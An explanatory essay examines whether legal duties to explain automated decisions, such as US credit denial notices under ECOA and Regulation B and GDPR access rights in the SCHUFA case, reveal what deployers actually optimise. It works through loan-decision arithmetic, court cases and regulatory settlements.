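# Do explanation mandates on AI decisions reveal what the deployer is really optimising?

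## What an explanation mandate asks for and why it might reveal an objective

An explanation mandate is a legal duty to give people reasons for a decision, or to describe how an organisation makes decisions of that kind. Such duties are older than machine learning. Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give applicants their reasons for refusing credit, and democracies generally expect public agencies to justify what they do. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, requires organisations that rely on automated decisions with serious effects on people to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". More recent laws cover workers whose shifts, pay or dismissal depend on software.

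The usual defence of explanation mandates is that they help the person who received a decision to correct an error in her file or challenge the outcome. In their *Science* article *"Explaining" Machine Learning Reveals Policy Challenges*, Coyle and Weller (2020) argued that the public also benefits, because organisations that have to explain their systems will have to be more explicit about what they want those systems to achieve. If they are right, a mandate is useful even when no applicant reads the explanation, because it puts pressure on the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses a decision system on people, whether or not it built the system.

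### The parts of a loan decision

Suppose someone applies to a bank for a £10,000 loan. The bank's software looks up her income, other debts, missed payments and time at her current address. Each fact the system counts for or against her is a criterion. The software combines the criteria into a score, in this case the estimated probability that she will default. Default is the system's target variable, the quantity its designers built it to predict or, in other systems, to raise.

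The bank could instead have predicted whether she would ever miss a payment, or how much profit she would bring in. These two targets can conflict. A customer who pays late every other month, and always pays the penalty fee, would score badly on missed payments and very well on profit.

A prediction alone does not settle whether to lend. The bank can go wrong by lending to someone who defaults or by refusing someone who would have repaid, and it has to put a cost on each error. Say that a repaid loan earns it £1,000 and a default loses it £4,000. If *p* is the probability of default, lending beats refusing when

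(1 − *p*) × 1,000 > *p* × 4,000,

which is true whenever *p* is below 1,000 / (1,000 + 4,000), or 20 per cent. That figure is the cut-off, the score at which the decision changes from yes to no. Now let a default lose the bank £9,000. The same sum gives a cut-off of 10 per cent, and an applicant with an estimated risk of 15 per cent, who would have got the loan before, does not get it. Nothing about her has changed, and neither has the prediction.

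The last ingredient is the set of constraints, which are limits that hold whatever the score, such as a ceiling on total lending, a ban on using race as a criterion, or a rule that approval rates for men and women must stay close together. The target variable, the weight given to each kind of error, the cut-off and the constraints together make up the system's objective, which is what the bank has set it up to achieve. The criteria are evidence used to predict the target variable, not part of the objective. This is a problem for Coyle and Weller's hope, because people who ask for reasons are mostly given criteria.

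The weight given to each type of error is the easiest part to overlook. Annabel Manley, writing for Cambridge's Bennett Institute for Public Policy, observes that designers often avoid the question by weighting all errors equally, which is itself a choice. Her counter-example in *Machine learning and the myth of neutral decision making* (2020) is a tool that Durham Constabulary developed with the University of Cambridge. Its designers gave more weight to "dangerous errors", such as granting bail to someone who goes on to commit a violent offence, than to "cautious errors", such as refusing bail to someone who would not have reoffended. The model therefore makes about twice as many cautious errors as dangerous ones. Writing the ratio down allows people to dispute it. Manley recommends that organisations state and justify their weights even when they are equal.

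What a deployer says a system is for (its stated objective) can differ from what the system's design and results show it to be for (its real objective). The reason is often innocent. Nobody can measure creditworthiness or need directly, so designers use a proxy, a measurable stand-in. But it is hard to tell whether a mismatch is innocent. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness in machine learning, discusses an algorithm that an American healthcare system used to pick patients for a programme of extra care. Its target variable was the cost of each patient's care. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found that the algorithm underestimated how much Black patients would benefit, because they cost less than other patients who were equally ill. The usual explanation is that cost was a bad proxy for need. The chapter raises another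 possibility, that the healthcare system may have wanted to cut costs, in which case the target variable suited its real objective. Patients would have learned a great deal if the target variable had been published, but not which explanation was true.

### Three duties and how far each one goes

Lawmakers use the word "explanation" for at least three duties. A duty to give reasons for one decision requires a bank, for example, to tell an applicant why it refused her. A duty to describe the general logic requires the bank to say how it treats applicants as a class. The GDPR's wording suggests this second duty, although lawyers still dispute how much it requires. A duty to state the target requires the deployer to say what it is trying to predict or increase.

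The gap between these duties comes from how designers build learning systems. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) distinguish two algorithms, a difference they say people often overlook. The trainer takes past data and an objective and produces a scoring rule. The screener is that scoring rule, and it is the only one of the two the applicant encounters. Reasons for a refusal, such as her debts being too high or her credit history too short, describe the screener. So does a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have had to be different for the decision to change. The objective went into the trainer before she applied. She could learn every criterion in the screener and still not know whether the bank had trained it on defaults or on profit.

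| Part of the system | Reasons for one decision | General logic | Statement of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | The few that weighed most in this case | The full list, perhaps with weights | None |
| Target variable | Absent | Present if the deployer says what the score predicts | Present |
| Cost of each error | Absent | Present only if the law asks for it | Present only if the law counts it as part of the target |
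| Cut-off | Sometimes present, as a pass mark | Present if the law asks how a score becomes a decision | Usually absent, unless the target is itself a pass mark |
| Constraints | Present only where one decided the case | The main ones | Absent |

A reader who knows the field can infer some of the missing information. If a bank publishes a cut-off of 10 per cent, anyone can do the sum above in reverse and conclude that it treats a default as nine times as costly as a lost good customer. The inference fails when a constraint sets the cut-off. A bank with money for only 500 loans will lend to the 500 safest applicants, so its cut-off reflects the size of its budget.

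A model's criteria can also reveal a fault in its target variable. The legal scholar Katherine Strandburg recounts a case in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools* (2019) in which researchers trained models to triage patients with pneumonia. One model was simple enough to read, and its readers noticed that it treated asthma as a sign of low risk. Hospitals had routinely sent asthmatic pneumonia patients to intensive care, where they did well. The data therefore recorded how patients fared after treatment, but the doctors wanted to know how much danger they were in before it. Finding the fault took a fully legible model and a team with medical knowledge, but a patient who learned only that asthma had counted as a sign of low risk would have had little to go on.

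### Coyle and Weller's argument

Coyle and Weller start from the fact that a learning system needs a quantity to optimise. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), in its primer *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, calls the mathematical form of this quantity an objective function and says it expresses how well a model achieves a goal that a human has specified. Without one, the training process has no basis for choosing one scoring rule over another.

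The users of the system then have to choose the quantity, because the data do not determine it. Suppose a government wants to protect households from financial ruin and can afford one subsidy. Household A has a 90 per cent chance of ruin, which the subsidy would lower to 85. Household B has a 30 per cent chance, which it would lower to 5. If the government wants the fewest ruined households overall, it should subsidise B, because that lowers the risk by 25 percentage points rather than five. If it wants to help whoever is worst off, it should subsidise A. *Roles for Computing in Social Change* (Abebe, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) reports that these two aims, both defensible readings of the same policy, can rank households in exactly opposite orders. A minister can promise to "protect vulnerable families" without choosing between the aims, but a programmer has to choose one before the software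 will run.

Coyle and Weller conclude that to explain what the system does, its users must explain what they told it to pursue and therefore what they were willing to give up, "exposing policy trade-offs that may have previously only been implicit and obscured". They expect that the public may then have to debate the weights. They add that technical methods of explanation will often work only where the organisation behind the system is trustworthy and accountable.

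The opening premise doesn't cover all automated decisions, because many involve no learned target of this kind. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan separate three forms of automation. An organisation may translate its existing rules into software, as many agencies do for welfare eligibility. This fixes the criteria, but nobody has to say what they are for. It may instead train a model to imitate past human decisions, such as teachers' marks for essays. The target variable is then whatever the humans would have decided, so the model can absorb their aims without anyone stating them. Or it may train a model to predict an outcome it cares about and base decisions on the prediction. Only this third form requires the organisation to name the outcome. Even then, it may combine several aims into one composite target, which the same chapter describes as unwieldy and rarely the subject of serious debate.

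A second difficulty is that the argument conflates writing the objective down, which automation requires, with making it known to other people, which explanation does. Either can happen without the other. A lender can train a model to maximise profit and tell nobody. A grant committee can decide by discussion and send each unsuccessful applicant its reasons without ever having fixed an objective.

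Kleinberg and colleagues base most of their case on the fact that a model's objective is written down. An employer who hires salespeople by intuition may lie about her motives, or may not know them. If she uses a trained model, a court can look up which outcome the trainer maximised and ask whether it was a reasonable one to choose. This requires records, so they want the law to make deployers store the training data and the other components for inspection. They warn that without such safeguards discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now. Abebe and colleagues are also cautious. They write that someone must decide how to formalise a problem, but that nothing guarantees the person will do so openly, and that cheap, readily available data often determines the choice.

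An explanation mandate should therefore be credited only with what it adds to automation, which can be substantial. American courts use "risk assessment" tools for people awaiting trial, and the legally relevant risk at a bail hearing is that the accused will flee or hurt someone. Abebe and colleagues note that the tools may instead forecast the chance of missing any court appointment, which people also do because they have no transport or mistook the time. The word "risk" hides this difference, whereas a statement of the target variable would give a defence lawyer something specific to challenge.

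### Why giving a reason might bind the giver

Coyle and Weller wrote about systems, but the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer had already argued in *Giving Reasons* (1995) that reasons have this power whoever gives them. A reason, he argued, is always more general than the decision it supports. If a bank tells an applicant that it refused her because she has lived at her address for less than a year, the reason also applies to everyone else who moved recently. The bank has committed itself to treating the next such applicant the same way or pointing to a relevant difference, though other considerations can outweigh that commitment. Because giving a reason can constrain later decisions, a decision-maker who is unsure about future cases may prefer to give none.

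If Schauer is right, the reasons a bank gives add up to something like a published policy. Someone who gathered enough refusal letters could reconstruct the rule and hold the bank to it. Two things weaken this prospect when software makes the decision. The criteria in a complex model interact, so a short history at one address may count heavily against one applicant and hardly at all against another, and citing "time at address" in a letter then commits the bank to very little. The collector would also reconstruct only the screener, and a consistent rule about addresses does not show whether the bank is avoiding defaults or seeking profit.

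Strandburg gives a better account of where the objective might be revealed. She thinks the debate has paid too much attention to explanations for the people being decided about. Large decision systems divide the work among agenda setters, who set the goals; rulemakers, who turn the goals into criteria; and adjudicators, who apply the criteria to cases. At a bank, these might be the board, the data scientists or an outside vendor, and the loan officers. Each group needs explanations from the others, both to coordinate and to check that nobody has departed from the goal. A rejected applicant gets a letter from the adjudicators, but what to optimise is a matter for the agenda setters and rulemakers, and the applicant takes no part in their discussions.

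Her essay also confines the "black box" problem to one part of a complex model, the path from its inputs to its output. The rest is as explainable as any ordinary rule: which criteria the designers handed over to software, which outcome variable they chose as a proxy and how they defined it, which facts the model takes in, and how human staff should combine its score with their own judgement. Strandburg sees no technical barrier to requiring explanations of all this, though she leaves open when the law does require them. Complexity can therefore excuse a deployer for being vague about how the model weighs an applicant's debts, but not about what the model predicts.

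Having to explain a decision may also improve it before any outsider reads the explanation. Strandburg calls this the "show your work" phenomenon. People who must write out their reasoning find gaps in it, and they find more if they expect criticism. An explanation mandate can therefore also help the deployer's own staff specify the objective better. However, many agencies buy their tools from vendors under confidentiality agreements, and they may be unable to explain the objective because they have never seen it.

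### The case for leaving aims unstated

All of this assumes that a stated objective is better than an unstated one. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave a reason to doubt this in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995). People who differ on fundamental principles can often agree on a result, and on a modest, low-level reason for it, provided nobody insists on going deeper. When they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more particular. Forcing them to name the principle might undo the agreement. Sunstein regards such agreements as a source of social stability and a way for people with different convictions to show one another respect.

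Coyle herself took up much the same objection within three months of the *Science* article. In an essay for the Brookings Institution, *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy* (2020), she asks whether emergency loans during the pandemic should have gone to the businesses with the most employees or to those most likely to repay. Officials can draw up criteria for a loan scheme without answering that question, but to automate the choice they must say whether the aim is to save jobs, maximise repayments or balance the two. Likewise, people who disagree over whether prison exists for retribution or rehabilitation can still agree on sentencing guidelines. "Compromises work by politely ignoring inconvenient contradictions," she writes, and no amount of explainability will resolve those contradictions.

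Coyle acknowledges that leaving objectives unstated has drawbacks. In the same essay she cites a model of American bail decisions that would cut the jail population by 40 per cent with no rise in reoffending, but might also refuse bail to a higher proportion of people from minorities. Some scholars welcome the exposure of such a trade-off, because a government could then require that equal proportions of each group get bail and still do better than human judges. Coyle accepts that this openness might eventually be healthy for democracy. But with that summer's algorithmic grading of English school-leavers in mind, she thinks it naive to expect openness to settle political conflict where people distrust the institutions involved.

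The reply is that vagueness also protects whoever makes the decision. An instruction to act in "the best interests of the child" or to hire "the most qualified applicant" leaves the real choice to someone further down, and Abebe and colleagues note that this person may face less scrutiny and have more room for individual bias. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, which Sunstein co-wrote, makes a version of this reply. It opens with the complaint that the ambiguity of human decisions often makes it extraordinarily hard to know whether anyone has discriminated.

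The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Sunstein's agreements are valuable because the people who make them answer to different constituencies and have to go on living together. A lender or a delivery company is seldom in that position, and its aims usually go unstated because nobody with power over it has asked. The argument from compromise is strongest for governments, but even there it weakens once an agency trains a model on an outcome. By then someone, quite possibly a contractor, has ended the compromise by choosing between jobs and repayments, and leaving the objective unstated only hides who chose it. If an agency only puts its agreed criteria into software, Coyle's point still holds, and demanding the objective might break an agreement that was working.

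Whether an explanation mandate reveals an objective therefore depends on the law and the deployer, and four questions help distinguish the cases. The first is what the deployer had left unstated, such as a criterion, the target variable, the weight given to an error, the cut-off or a constraint. The second is what the law required and who was entitled to the answer. The third is what was revealed, and whether it came from the explanation or from a lawsuit, a leak or someone's experiment. The fourth is what changed afterwards, especially for anyone trying to specify what the system should optimise.

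## Credit denial notices in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) requires American lenders to explain refusals of credit. Congress passed the Act in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976 Congress extended it to race, religion, national origin and age, and gave refused applicants a right to the lender's reasons. Lenders give these reasons in an adverse action notice, a letter they must send when they refuse credit or worsen its terms. The notice must state the principal reasons, meaning the few main factors behind the decision.

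### What a lender has to disclose

Congress wanted rejected credit applicants to learn why they had been refused. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, quote a 1976 Senate report that predicted "a pervasive and valuable educational benefit". Until then, lenders could reject applicants by saying only that they did not meet the lender's standards. Now lenders would have to give specific reasons, such as short residence in the area, a recent change of job or too much existing debt. Requiring lenders to explain each refusal was also meant to make it harder for them to discriminate and help others detect it when they do. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer lending, later set out this second purpose in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023).

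Both purposes concern the lender's criteria. An applicant who wants to repair her record needs to know which facts the lender held against her, and a court needs to know them to check whether the lender used a forbidden one. Neither needs to know the lender's objective, and Congress did not require lenders to state it.

Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires lenders to give specific reasons for a denial. Under section 1002.9(b)(2), a lender cannot just cite its "internal standards or policies" or tell the applicant that she failed to reach a qualifying score. The official commentary, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender may not leave out a principal reason because it looks odd, so if the age of the applicant's car counted heavily against her, the notice must include it, even if she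 cannot see what it has to do with repaying a loan. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help.

If software scores a credit application and a loan officer then reviews it, the reasons in the denial notice must come from whichever stage the applicant failed. If a single fact, such as a past bankruptcy, triggers automatic refusal, the lender must name that fact. This is the only situation in which a notice reliably discloses a constraint.

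However, the official commentary, which first appeared in 1985, makes a large concession to lenders. A lender "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant", so it may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The Senate report had given short residence as an example of a useful reason, so the commentary lets lenders omit a detail that the report's example included.

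The applicant would benefit most from the missing "how", because it would tell her which way to change and by how much. For Coyle and Weller's argument, the missing "why" matters more, because a lender explaining why the age of a car counts would have to connect it to what the lender was predicting. The commentary assumes that this is creditworthiness and does not require the lender to explain the connection.

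### The Atlanta petrol card

An early court case shows roughly how much a notice can achieve. In April 1978 a white woman named Cherry, who lived in a mostly non-white part of Atlanta, sued Amoco Oil for refusing her a petrol credit card. Amoco's letter listed three reasons: her level of income, her type of bank references, and its "credit experience in your immediate geographical area". The last of these referred to her zip code. Cherry argued that in a city with segregated housing, scoring people by zip code amounted to scoring them by race.

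Amoco replied that a white applicant could not complain of discrimination against black people. The federal district court rejected this argument in *Cherry v. Amoco Oil Co* (1979) because the Act protects "any applicant". It let the case go to trial.

The evidence, as the judge described it in *Cherry v. Amoco Oil Co* (1980), supported the letter's explanation. Amoco's computer scored 38 factors. One was a rating from 1 to 5 for the applicant's zip code, based on how often existing customers there had fallen behind on payments. A 3 was neutral, and Cherry's area had a 1. Nobody disputed that she would have got the card if her area had been rated 3 or higher and everything else had stayed the same. The notice therefore disclosed a true and decisive criterion, which was not among the 19 sample reasons on the government's model form.

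She still lost. Her expert, a sociologist, had shown that Amoco refused more people in areas with more black residents. The judge faulted this analysis for testing the combined effect of all 38 factors when the complaint was about one of them, and for using census figures for whole areas, whose residents might not resemble the people who applied to Amoco. Better figures were hard to get because the law forbids most lenders from asking an applicant's race. The judge then looked at the map herself and found that Amoco had given low ratings to every predominantly non-white zip code in the central part of the region, where close to 70 per cent of greater Atlanta's black residents lived. But Amoco had also given low ratings to many white areas, including some wealthy ones. Of the people living in low-rated areas, 60 per cent were white.

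The judge described evidence that might have won the case. If, among people with adequate incomes, zip codes counted against a large share of black people but only a small share of white people, Amoco would have had to show that the zip code ratings made its scoring more predictive. It would then have had to say what it was predicting and how much the zip codes contributed. The case ended before that point, so the judge had to presume what Amoco wanted. She wrote that a creditor presumably acts to assure "the creditworthiness of its customers and the maximum sales of its products".

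Limiting unpaid bills and selling more petrol can conflict. A petrol company can tolerate more unpaid bills than a bank if its cardholders buy more petrol, and its cut-off for granting credit depends on how it balances the two aims. The letter showed a criterion, and the trial showed the rating scale and how much it had mattered to Cherry, but neither showed how the company balanced those aims.

### How a lender picks the reasons

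Amoco scored applicants on 38 factors and named three of them in its denial notice. Any lender with a scoring system has to choose which factors to name, and the choice depends on how it measures which ones lowered the applicant's score most.

Imagine a lender that scores only three factors and approves anyone with at least 160 points. An applicant gets 60 for her payment history, 30 for card use (the less of her credit limit she uses, the higher the score) and 20 for the age of her accounts. Her total is 110. The lender could rank her weaknesses by how far each score falls below the maximum, the average for all applicants, or the average for applicants who only just passed.

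| Factor | Her score | Shortfall from the maximum | Shortfall from the average of all applicants | Shortfall from the average of narrow passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 60 | 40 (maximum 100) | 20 (average 80) | 18 (average 78) |
| Card use | 30 | 50 (maximum 80) | 10 (average 40) | 25 (average 55) |
| Account age | 20 | 35 (maximum 55) | 30 (average 50) | 13 (average 33) |

Card use is the applicant's worst factor and account age her least bad when a lender compares her scores with the maximum, but the order reverses when it compares them with the average of all applicants.

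The lender is not free to choose between these two. The CFPB commentary names both methods that use averages and accepts any other that gives "substantially similar" results. It does not name shortfall from the maximum, so a lender using that method would have to show that its results resembled those of an approved one. But the approved methods can produce different lists, and both lists would be lawful. If people who narrowly pass tend to be newer borrowers who keep their card balances low, as in the last column, comparing her with them puts card use back on top.

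An applicant who is told she was denied credit because of "card use" can start paying off her card, but if the stated reason is "account age", she can only wait. A lender that considers three factors could name them all in the notice. One that considers 38 has to leave most of them out, and which ones it leaves out depends on the method it uses to choose reasons.

None of these methods starts from the cut-off, as Barocas and colleagues point out. The applicant in the table is 50 points short. Bringing her account age up to the average would add 30 points, and a perfect payment history would add 40, so neither alone would get her the loan. The only single change that would is a perfect score for card use, which adds exactly 50, but the all-applicant method ranks card use last. A counterfactual explanation would have identified that change. This doesn't make the notice wrong, because the two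 kinds of explanation serve different needs, as Barocas and colleagues note. A principal reason identifies what counted most against an applicant, while a counterfactual shows her how to succeed next time. A counterfactual might also conceal that the decision depended mainly on something she could never change.

The same paper identifies assumptions that both kinds of explanation share and that the applicant cannot check. One is that changing a factor corresponds to an action a person can take. Someone told to raise her income may find a better-paid job, which resets her length of employment, and then be refused for that instead. Another is that a lender can compare unlike factors using only how they vary in its data. One lender's data might equate a year in a job with $5,000 of income and a competitor's with $10,000, so the two could give the same person different reasons. A third is that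 nothing else in the applicant's life depends on the factor, but she may need to change jobs for health insurance regardless of the effect on her credit.

The last assumption is that the model stays the same while the applicant acts on the advice, always rewards movement in the same direction, and gives only yes or no answers. Learned models often meet none of these conditions. One might favour people with two to four years in a job over people with five or more. An applicant who reads "length of employment" in a notice from that lender cannot tell whether she has been in her job too long or not long enough.

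Real lenders also choose an interest rate, so a lender that explains how to qualify for a loan must decide which rate the explanation is for. It could choose the rate the applicant would want or the rate that earns the lender the most. In the second case, the lender's real objective would shape the explanation, and the applicant could not tell.

Barocas and colleagues conclude that the law should at least make lenders disclose how they generate the reasons they give. They also suggest a legal duty to explain in the applicant's interest, like the duty a lawyer owes a client. Lenders could offer several explanations, or a tool that lets applicants try out changes. But with enough answers an outsider could reconstruct the model, which lenders have commercial reasons to prevent.

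### Two lenders with the same letter

Lenders with different objectives can send the same notice. So even if a lender gives accurate reasons, publishes its method, and names the factors that counted most, readers cannot identify its objective from the notice.

Take two lenders that use the same scoring model and the same method of choosing reasons. Both estimate that an applicant has a 12 per cent risk of default, and both would earn $12 if she repaid. The first would lose $108 if she defaulted. Its expected return in dollars is

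0.88 × 12 − 0.12 × 108 = 10.56 − 12.96 = −2.40,

so it refuses her because the loan would lose money. The second lender recovers more from borrowers who default and would lose only $60. For it the same sum gives

0.88 × 12 − 0.12 × 60 = 10.56 − 7.20 = +3.36.

The second lender would profit from the loan, but it refuses her too because it has promised its investors never to lend to anyone whose default risk is above 10 per cent. The first lender's objective penalises defaults heavily, while the second's includes a constraint. The model scored her the same way for both, so the two letters list the same factors in the same order. The rule about automatic refusals does not reveal the second lender's cap, because it concerns negative facts in the applicant's record and the cap applies to her overall risk.

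Collecting more letters would not distinguish the two lenders. The first breaks even at a default risk of 12 / (12 + 108), or 10 per cent, which is also the second's cap. If every loan has these payoffs, the lenders accept and refuse the same people. Publishing the cut-off would not help much either. Anyone who treated 10 per cent as the break-even point would infer that a default loses nine times what a good loan earns, which is correct for the first lender, but the true figure for the second is five.

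The difference matters when someone tries to change the outcome. If a government offered to cover half of any loss from default, the first lender's expected return on this applicant would rise to +4.08, and it would lend to her. The second would still refuse, because its cap does not depend on its losses. An official deciding whether to fund such a scheme would need to know the cost each lender assigns to a default and the constraints it works under. Regulation B does not require a lender to state either in the notice.

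### What examiners and investigators found

The argument so far has assumed that lenders report their criteria truthfully. Amoco did, but the Department of Justice (1980) alleged that its contemporary Montgomery Ward, a large retailer, gave refused applicants reasons it had never considered and left out characteristics it had considered. Customers could hardly have detected such misreporting from their letters alone. Ward settled as soon as the government filed its complaint, agreeing to send proper notices, stop using zip codes or similar geographic factors, and pay a $175,000 penalty.

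Machine learning makes it harder even for honest lenders to write accurate denial notices. The CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (January 2025) reported on examinations of unnamed car-loan and credit-card companies. Some of the car lenders used models with more than a thousand input variables, so a notice with four reasons would mention fewer than one in 250. Lenders with such models often use separate software to estimate afterwards which inputs drove a score. The examiners found that the car lenders had never checked whether their method of selecting reasons was accurate, and ordered them to test it. The lenders have since revised their procedures.

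The examiners also asked why all those variables were there. The car lenders had kept any variable that appeared to improve accuracy, without measuring by how much. They had no clear business justification for some variables that their own analysis had linked most closely to traits such as race. The lenders had never worked out what purpose these variables served, so they were not hiding one.

Examiners found worse outcomes for Black and Hispanic applicants than for white applicants at the card companies. They used freely available software to build alternative models, and for most of the models under review they found one that appeared to narrow the gap meaningfully while predicting about as well. They told the companies to look for such alternatives themselves, document the specific business needs each model served, and set standards for judging whether it met them. If a company counted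 accurate prediction of default among those needs, it had to measure how much accuracy it would lose with each alternative and record why it chose its model.

This is the closest match to Coyle and Weller's prediction in the American credit regulation described here, because it made lenders name a target and say what they would give up for it. But the pressure to do so came from the ban on discrimination, and lenders gave their answers to examiners. The examiners' findings on notices led only to more accurate lists of criteria.

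A settlement between Massachusetts and the student-loan company Earnest, announced in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), gives a closer view of how notices go wrong inside a company. The Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance* sets out what its investigators believed they had found. Earnest denied the allegations.

The investigators alleged that Earnest's models scored applicants partly on their education, including the rank of their school and the type of their degree. Until September 2017 its refinancing model also used the "cohort default rate", a government figure for how often an institution's former students fail to repay their loans. An applicant could therefore lose points because other people from her college had not repaid theirs, much as Cherry had lost points for her neighbours. The state alleged that this criterion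 penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones.

Applicants had little chance of learning about it. When Earnest's staff refused an application manually, they chose between one and three reasons from a drop-down menu, and various versions of the menu omitted some of the education criteria. If the real reason was missing, the employee picked another. Earnest later used a model to generate reasons automatically, but it sometimes failed to produce a specific one. An employee with no insight into how the scoring model had decided then had to work out why it had refused the application.

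The investigators found the hidden criteria, and they said the notices had helped to hide them. The explanation mandate still helped, because the law requires accurate reasons. This made the menu itself a violation, and anyone checking it had to compare the reasons Earnest gave with the criteria it used to score applicants.

The investigators also learned something about what Earnest's models were for. The refinancing model began as a scorecard, with variables and weights that people chose by guessing what would predict default. Until 2018 underwriters could overrule it, using a five-page list of factors with no written guidance on how to balance them. They also had a theory that certain degrees and jobs lead to high incomes, so a lawyer at a top firm might get a better rate than her score implied. The state alleged that Earnest then designed its model for new student loans, at least in part,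 to replicate the decisions made in refinancing. If so, the second model's target variable was the earlier judgement of Earnest's own staff, and the model would have reproduced their preference for future high earners even if no one had adopted that as a goal. Even a perfect notice would have named a factor such as "degree type" without disclosing any of this.

Earnest paid $2.5 million and agreed to stop using school rank and the cohort default rate. It also agreed to end a rule that automatically refused anyone who was neither a citizen nor a green-card holder. It must use interpretable models and be able to check that every reason in every notice is accurate. It must also keep an inventory of the algorithms and data behind each model, which is close to the record-keeping that Kleinberg and colleagues wanted. The state can demand the underlying data, but the settlement does not require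 Earnest to tell applicants what its models predict.

### The law in late 2026

US lenders must still give reasons for denying credit, although some official guidance on this duty is no longer in force after a change of policy in Washington. Under the previous administration, the CFPB issued two circulars on notices and complex models. In Circular 2022-03, it warned that a lender could not excuse a failure to give reasons by saying its model was too opaque to explain. In Circular 2023-03, it wrote that if a model refused someone because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably be too vague. If a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of where she shopped, it would probably have to give more detail than "purchasing history", such as the type of shop.

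The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*. The circulars had interpreted the law without adding to it, and the provisions they relied on remain. Lenders must still give specific reasons under the statute and accurate ones under the commentary. A lender that wants to give "purchasing history" as a reason now has one fewer official document against it, but Massachusetts relied on the same federal notice rules in its settlement with Earnest two months after the withdrawal.

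In November 2026 the Federal Reserve warned that the rent and employment records lenders use can act as proxies for unfair lending (PYMNTS, *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny*, 2026). A notice that cites "rental history" can be accurate and still leave the applicant unable to judge whether her rent record predicts default or mainly reflects where she lives. The same month, Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, criticised a new AI framework from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. The group said the framework did not address models that refuse creditworthy people without a clear reason (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants*, 2026). It wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision that involves AI, along with independent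 audits of lending models. The audits would reveal more than the explanations about what a lender is optimising.

Colorado has tried to go further than federal law. The AI Act that its legislature passed in 2024 covered lending among other important decisions. It would have made deployers tell people a system's purpose before using it on them. After an adverse decision, deployers would also have had to give the principal reasons and explain how, and how much, the system had contributed. Legislators have since amended the Act, and the amended law takes effect in January 2027. The purpose requirement in the 2024 text was loose enough that a lender could have written "to assess creditworthiness" without saying whether the system's target was missed payments, default or profit.

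The most consequential federal change of 2026 was the CFPB's amendment of Regulation B, which does not concern notices. The bureau narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit, restricted special lending programmes for disadvantaged groups, and ended liability for disparate impact, the principle that a lender may not use a practice that harms a protected group without a legitimate business justification, whatever its intentions. Rouzer (2026) describes the changes in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, a press release from the National Consumer Law Center. On 29 October 2026 the National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers sued to overturn them, with the Center among their lawyers. The attorneys general of Massachusetts and 13 other states maintain, in their *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination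 Protections*, that disparate-impact claims remain valid and that federal agencies cannot rewrite laws passed by Congress.

Under the principle of disparate impact, Amoco might have had to show what its zip codes predicted, and examiners told card companies to document what their models were for. A refused applicant will still receive the principal reasons for the refusal, but unless the lawsuit succeeds, Regulation B will no longer help her make the lender justify a suspicious-looking reason, such as Cherry's zip code, on the basis of its effects.

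## Credit scoring in Austria and Germany under the GDPR

American lenders have to give their own reasons for refusing an applicant, but businesses in Austria and Germany often refuse customers mainly because of a score bought from another company. Credit agencies such as Germany's SCHUFA collect payment records on most adults and sell scores to banks, phone companies and online shops. The agency knows how it calculated a score, but the business that buys the score decides who gets a contract and may know little beyond the number. A refused customer could therefore ask both companies without getting a full explanation from either.

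### Whether the GDPR grants a right to explanation

The rules here come from data protection law, and most do not mention credit. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In cases of contract or consent, the person has the right to have a human look at the case, to give their side of it and to contest the result.

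Article 15, the right of access, lets anyone ask an organisation what data it holds about them. Paragraph 1(h) requires an organisation that makes automated decisions of this kind to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and to describe the significance and expected consequences for the person.

The word "explanation" appears in recital 71, part of the GDPR's non-binding preamble, but in neither article. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi concluded that there was no right to an explanation of a particular decision, and that companies owed only a general description of their systems. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their other rights, and that nobody can contest a decision using only a general description.

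Someone who wants to know the objective might still prefer the first reading, because a general description is more likely to include what the system predicts than an account of one decision is.

### The SCHUFA judgment

The Court of Justice of the European Union first dealt with credit scores in December 2023, in case C-634/21. A lender had rejected an applicant after receiving an unfavourable score from the credit agency SCHUFA. When the applicant asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA outlined its method in general terms but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It also argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

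The Court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision. This applies if a third party "draw[s] strongly" on the score, which the law firm Heuking (2026) describes as the score being decisive for what the third party then does, such as granting a loan. If only the lender's action counted as the decision, the lender would owe an explanation it could not give, and the agency that could explain the score would have no duty to do so.

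This puts the duty on the company that knows the criteria, but it reveals less about the rest of the objective. SCHUFA still tells consumers that its score is "merely a decision-making aid", that each company has its own guideline for when to conclude a contract, and that it therefore cannot say which score will be enough. SCHUFA is right that it does not control the whole objective, because it chooses the target variable but its customers choose the cut-off, and so how much weight to give each kind of error.

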